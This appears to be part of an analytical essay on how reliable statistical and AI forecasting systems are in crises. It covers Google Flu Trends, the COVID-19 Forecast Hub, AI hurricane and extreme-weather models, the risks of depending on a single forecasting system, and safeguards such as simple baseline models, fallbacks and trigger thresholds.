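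Google revised the model that year. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 it made headlines for estimating more than twice the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause than alarming news stories, which may have led healthy people to search for flu that winter but can't explain two years of overestimates. In 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase searches about flu even if flu itself did not increase. Outsiders could not check this properly because Google never published the 45 terms it used.

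A simple projection from the CDC's old reports and the time of year would have been more accurate than Google's system, with an average error of 0.311 compared with 0.486. Combining the two and correcting for recent errors reduced the average error to 0.232. So the searches contained useful information, but Google should have kept checking its estimates against the CDC's and adjusting them. In *Twitter* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), a reply to other researchers, the same team stressed that these faults are not inherent to forecasting from big data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

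### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

For COVID-19, the CDC relied on forecasts from many models. The agency and a research lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Teams could use any data and method. By May 2022 the Hub had received over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The CDC could set up the Hub quickly because it had supported open flu-forecasting contests since the 2013–14 season, as *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* describes.

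Each model gave a range of possible numbers. For example, it might give deaths a 97.5 per cent chance of staying below a certain figure. Every week the Hub combined the models' forecasts into an ensemble. For much of the pandemic, it did this by taking the median of their figures at each level of probability. The CDC then posted the forecasts on its website.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the ensemble was more consistently accurate than the individual models at forecasting deaths. Ensembles also did best in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, which examined about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. The forecasts' 95 per cent intervals should have contained the actual number of cases 19 times in 20. But while the big waves were growing, when hospitals most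 needed to know how many beds to prepare, the intervals contained it less than half the time.

Taking the median of several models' forecasts can hide the start of a wave. If seven models forecast 10,000 cases and three forecast 30,000, the median is 10,000. This usually protects users from a few bad models, but at the start of a wave, the three with higher forecasts may be the only ones that have detected it.

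Accuracy also fell quickly as teams forecast further ahead. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that the ensemble's case forecasts three and four weeks ahead were no better than assuming the latest count would continue. Forecasts of deaths were more reliable, probably because most people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected. The study attributes much of the difficulty of forecasting cases in autumn 2020 to rapidly changing restrictions. After similar results in the United States, the Hub's organisers temporarily stopped publishing longer-range ensemble forecasts of cases.

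Stopping was sensible because a hospital could forecast just as well by copying last week's number. But a hospital that had built its staffing plans around the four-week forecast would have needed another method at short notice. The CDC says its forecasts help with allocating resources and preparing health services, but publishing a forecast does not show that anyone made a better decision with it. The evidence for the Hub's accuracy is much stronger than the evidence for its effect on decisions.

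### AI models in the 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

AI has been more successful with hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind every six hours, and checks all its forecasts after the season. In 2025 it used the new AI weather models in live forecasting for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the centre's official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model. The centre will probably not publish its figures for 2026 until spring, but Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports unofficial figures up to 6 September, calculated by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre.

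| Season | Position of the storm | Strength of the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better up to 3 days ahead | Official forecasts better at 12 hours and 4 days, otherwise about equal |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind better from 2 to 5 days ahead | Official forecasts among the best throughout; DeepMind behind some other models beyond 2 days |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | DeepMind better, by up to 30 per cent at 5 days | About equal |

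The 2025 comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available. The forecasters could consult DeepMind's output and many other models before issuing their own forecasts, so the comparison is not between a machine and people working alone. Their Pacific forecasts for two to five days ahead would have been more accurate on average if they had copied DeepMind's.

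The centre accepts slightly larger errors in return for forecasts that do not swing back and forth, because a county cannot order an evacuation at noon, cancel it at six and order it again at midnight. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its early forecasts shifted erratically. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. A ministry that judged forecasts only by their average error would miss this difference.

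Forecasters also seem to improve on the models when storms strengthen suddenly. Rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum winds in 24 hours, can turn a moderate hurricane into a disaster before people have time to leave. Over 2023–25, Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts caught more of these cases than the models did, with a better balance of hits, misses and false alarms. That sample includes two seasons before DeepMind's model was in use, so it's weak evidence that people would still beat the newest AI.

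*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, which introduces Google's WeatherNext Cyclones model, claims an average lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading models on storms from 2023 to 2025, so its four-day forecast would be about as good as another leading model's three-day forecast. These are the developers' own results, but the official verification makes a real advantage on storm tracks easy to believe. An extra day of warning is very valuable to a city that needs two days to evacuate.

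### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Accurate forecasts in past seasons don't show how well an AI model will predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with a model called FourCastNet. They trained one version without any data from times when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms. They trained a control version on an equally small dataset that included the strong storms.

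They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The control version forecast these storms fairly well. The version trained without strong storms hardly ever forecast pressure below 980 hectopascals, though the pressure in the real storms fell below 970. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day, but every forecast from this version showed the storm weakening at first.

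A user could not have detected the problem from the usual scores. The deprived version forecast ordinary weather, weak storms and even the tracks of strong storms about as well as the other versions did. Its forecasts of Lee also showed no sign of a problem. An official would have seen a set of forecasts that agreed on a moderate hurricane.

The model did much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from its training data. It could apparently apply some of what it had learned about strong storms in the Atlantic to the Pacific, and vice versa. This ability may also explain a successful forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* studies AI forecasts of that event, and other researchers say that the model GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because its training data included similar weather elsewhere.

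### Are AI models worse at record-breaking weather?

Researchers debated for much of 2026 whether real AI models have the weakness that Sun and colleagues created on purpose. In April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported that they do, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared several AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based model on cases where heat, cold or wind broke a local record. The physics-based model was consistently more accurate in these cases, even though the AI models were generally better on ordinary days. The AI models' errors grew as records fell by wider margins, as if something capped their forecasts near the old record.

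Some of this can happen even when the forecasts are sound. The AI models in that study gave a single number, and training had pushed most of them towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 degrees, the best single forecast is 38. Researchers who then look only at days that reached 40 will always find that forecast 2 degrees too low, even though it was the best one to make beforehand.

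Newer models avoid this by producing many possible outcomes, which users can turn into probabilities. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four of these models with the physics-based ensemble on weather from 2022, counting false alarms as well as missed records. The AI models did better for heat and cold at almost every forecast range. Their advantage on heat grew with the margin over the old record, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast extreme records too often, while their advantage on wind shrank as the margin grew. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, also found a clear AI advantage on heat and confirmed it with readings from weather stations.

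Machine forecasts of hurricanes are also strong on most things but weak on wind. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored how much probability each system gave to the places where storms went. One of Google's models beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but it tended to underestimate peak winds at short and medium range. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that an older model, Pangu-Weather, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

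The type of error matters as much as the number of errors. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single-number forecasts and found that the AI models mostly missed extremes, while the physics-based model mostly raised false alarms. The models' ranking depended on how the score penalised these errors. The city whose flood barriers cost 1 and prevent damage of 50 loses as much from one miss as from 50 false alarms, so it might be better off with the physics-based model even if that model had a worse average score.

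Biegert and colleagues also found that the differences came mainly from poor calibration, not from an inability to tell dangerous days from safe ones. Users can often correct poor calibration. The European centre's AI model predicted hurricane strength less accurately than a simple climate average, but in August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that, in tests on 2025 storms, cut the error to a third of its previous size. The centre has not yet extended the correction to the ensembles that forecasters prefer, and a correction fitted to past storms may fail on a stronger one.

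AI weather models therefore seem able to forecast some conditions beyond past records, at least for heat. But a new local record usually exceeds the old one only slightly, and the training data often include more extreme values from other places. Sun and colleagues' experiment is still the best evidence of what happens when a whole class of event is missing from the training data.

### The Silicon Valley Bank collapse

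Hurricanes are easier to forecast than political or financial crises because they don't respond to forecasts and hundreds of them have left detailed records. Brookings' *Uncomfortable ground truths* distinguishes systems that predict natural events from those that predict social behaviour, and warns that national security leaders may rely too heavily on the latter without understanding their limits. A good record on hurricanes is a reason to trust a hurricane model, but it is almost no evidence that an AI forecaster can predict a bank run.

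Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Futures markets swung towards an end to interest-rate rises, but the Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts. According to Good Judgment, they held steady because the Federal Reserve itself had signalled nothing. The Fed raised rates on 22 March.

Good Judgment argues that an AI forecaster that starts from market prices could not have done the same. This is plausible, but nobody ran such a system that week, and Good Judgment chose the example itself. Its account also omits the probabilities, so readers cannot use it to score them.

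One outcome also can't show that the market overreacted. Several more banks might have failed, and the Fed might then have paused. If the true chance of a pause was 40 per cent, a market forecast of 40 per cent was correct and a forecaster who gave it 5 per cent was lucky. Judging whether a forecaster who sticks to a forecast is disciplined or complacent requires a record across many shocks, including those in which the alarming news turned out to matter.

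### Depending on one system

A ministry that uses an AI forecaster every day may stop employing people who can manage without it. Suppose this saves 2 million a year. There is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis in any year, a 5 per cent chance that the system will be unavailable or useless during it, and a bad decision would then cost 400 million. The expected cost is

0.10 × 0.05 × 400 million = 2 million

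so the saving only just covers the risk. But systems are more likely to fail in a crisis than at other times. Demand surges, an enemy may attack the network, and the questions are unfamiliar. If the chance of failure during a crisis is really 25 per cent, the expected cost rises to 10 million. The ministry can't work out that figure from how often the system fails in a normal month. Nor can it hire experienced analysts in the week that the strait closes.

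Agencies that use the same supplier's forecasting system can also all miss the same crisis. Suppose ten agencies each have a forecaster that misses one crisis in ten. The chance that all ten miss the same crisis is 1 in 10 billion if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all use the same system. On average, one agency in ten misses a given crisis either way, but with separate systems, those that predicted it can lend staff and supplies to those that didn't.

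Buying systems from different companies helps only if those systems learned different things. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models from different developers tended to make errors on the same events, and suggested that shared training data might be the cause. Even if it is less accurate on average, a physics-based model is a better backup for an AI model than a second AI model.

A supplier can also withdraw a model at short notice, for example because of a security problem or a contract dispute. An agency whose forecaster runs on a rented language model may have no direct contract with the company that controls it. Switching to another model can restore the service within hours, but the forecaster will have no record of scored forecasts with the new model. Agencies should therefore run at least one alternative regularly, before they need it. Even at the hurricane centre, some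 AI systems in 2025 were not consistently available in time for forecasters to use.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Governments can decide in advance what they will do when a forecast passes a threshold, which avoids arguments during the emergency. United Nations agencies in Bangladesh had agreed to go on standby if a ten-day forecast predicted severe flooding on the Jamuna river, and to release money if a five-day forecast did. In July 2020 the forecasts crossed both thresholds, and over 23,000 households received about $53 each before the flood peaked. The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating than similar households that had received nothing.

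That is good evidence that early cash helps, but weaker evidence for the trigger itself, because the study didn't compare the trigger with an official's judgement based on the same forecast. Triggers can also turn a model's errors into wrong decisions. If a disaster fund pays out when the forecast wind reaches 100 knots, and the model underestimates peak winds by 10 per cent, a storm of 108 knots produces a forecast of 97 and the fund pays nothing. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose it for a particular model and revisit it whenever the model changes.

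Forecasts can also fluctuate from one run to the next. One that crosses the threshold at noon may drop back below it by six. The fund could require two forecasts in a row above the threshold, which would prevent many false starts but delay action by six hours. Where preparation is cheap, the two-stage design in Bangladesh is better, because the early, less reliable forecast triggers only preparation.

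Better evidence supports running a simple model alongside the complicated one. Google Flu Trends would have failed this test long before 2013, since projections from old CDC reports were already more accurate. The COVID-19 comparisons also tested complicated models against a simple one, and they led the Hub to suspend its longer-range case forecasts.

The hurricane centre uses simple models to judge whether large errors come from difficult storms or poor forecasting. One of them, CLIPER5, predicts a storm's path from its recent movement and the behaviour of past storms, without using any data on the current atmosphere. A similar model predicts strength. In 2025 the centre's errors on the strength of Atlantic storms were 40 to 50 per cent above the five-year average in forecasts made two and a half days or more ahead, while the simple strength model's errors were up to 90 per cent above their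 own average. The storms were unusually difficult to predict, and the official forecasts kept most of their advantage over the simple model.

Simple models can't detect every failure. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a simple model also trained without strong storms would probably have missed Hurricane Lee too. Simple models work best when the complicated system gradually becomes inaccurate over weeks, as Google's did, and an agency still collects the old data to compare it with.

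The hurricane centre also has a fallback that it uses every six hours. The big weather models finish too late for the forecast they are meant to inform, so the centre takes the previous run, provided it is no more than 12 hours old, and shifts it to match the storm's current position. The scores in the official verification are for these adjusted versions, so the fallback has its own track record, unlike most agencies' emergency plans, which have never produced a forecast that anyone scored.

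The National Hurricane Center added a period of testing before any operational use of AI models, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. A ministry could also test its staff by switching its AI forecaster off for one unannounced day each quarter. Staff would answer that day's questions without it, and the ministry would later score their forecasts against the ones the system would have given. Such drills would show whether staff can still do the work themselves, though there seems to be no evidence yet on whether the drills improve decisions in a real emergency.

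### Human judgement fails in crises too

Defenders of machine forecasts can reply that these criticisms hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Exhausted officials misread reports, go along with the majority and prepare for the previous crisis. A forecaster that misses one disaster in ten is an improvement if the officials it replaces would have missed three in ten.

The reply is right that a machine's failure in a crisis doesn't show that people would do better. The hurricane results are a clear case in which official forecasters would have made worse track forecasts without machines. But comparing people and machines in a crisis requires a record of how both performed, not an assumption that either would have failed.

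The choice of cases can change which forecaster looks better. Suppose a pundit gives every possible crisis a 90 per cent chance, a careful forecaster gives each 30 per cent, and 30 out of 100 happen. On those 30 alone, the pundit has a Brier score of 0.01 and the careful forecaster 0.49 (lower is better). On all 100, the pundit scores 0.57 and the careful forecaster 0.21. Inquiries after a disaster nearly always make the first comparison, because crises that didn't happen don't lead to inquiries. Evaluators therefore have to choose the cases before they know the outcomes, for instance by including every occasion on which the ministry raised its alert level.

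For each case, the ministry needs the three forecasts already suggested for checking overrides (the staff's own, the machine's, and the staff's after seeing the machine's), plus a fourth from a simple rule. It should then compare the losses each would have led to at its own threshold. If the machine beats both the unaided staff and the staff who have seen its forecast, the ministry should restrict overrides in a crisis. If staff who have seen the forecast beat the machine, as hurricane forecasters may when storms strengthen suddenly, the ministry should keep paying them to make overrides.

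*Chimeric forecasting* reports a pandemic experiment close to this design. In six surveys, researchers asked people on two forecasting platforms to predict US COVID-19 cases and deaths, using the same targets as the computer models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Adding the human forecasts to the models' forecasts improved the predictions of cases but made little difference for deaths. Six surveys are far too few to show how people and models compare at turning points, when the models did worst.

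The hurricane centre's verification covers three of the four kinds of forecast for every storm: those from simple models, from complicated models and from people who have seen both. It has no forecasts from people who haven't seen any model. The Atlantic alone supplied 240 official forecasts in 2025. Wars and bank runs are much rarer, so to compare forecasts of them, governments would have to pool their cases and include near misses, such as each time a navy threatened the strait and then withdrew.
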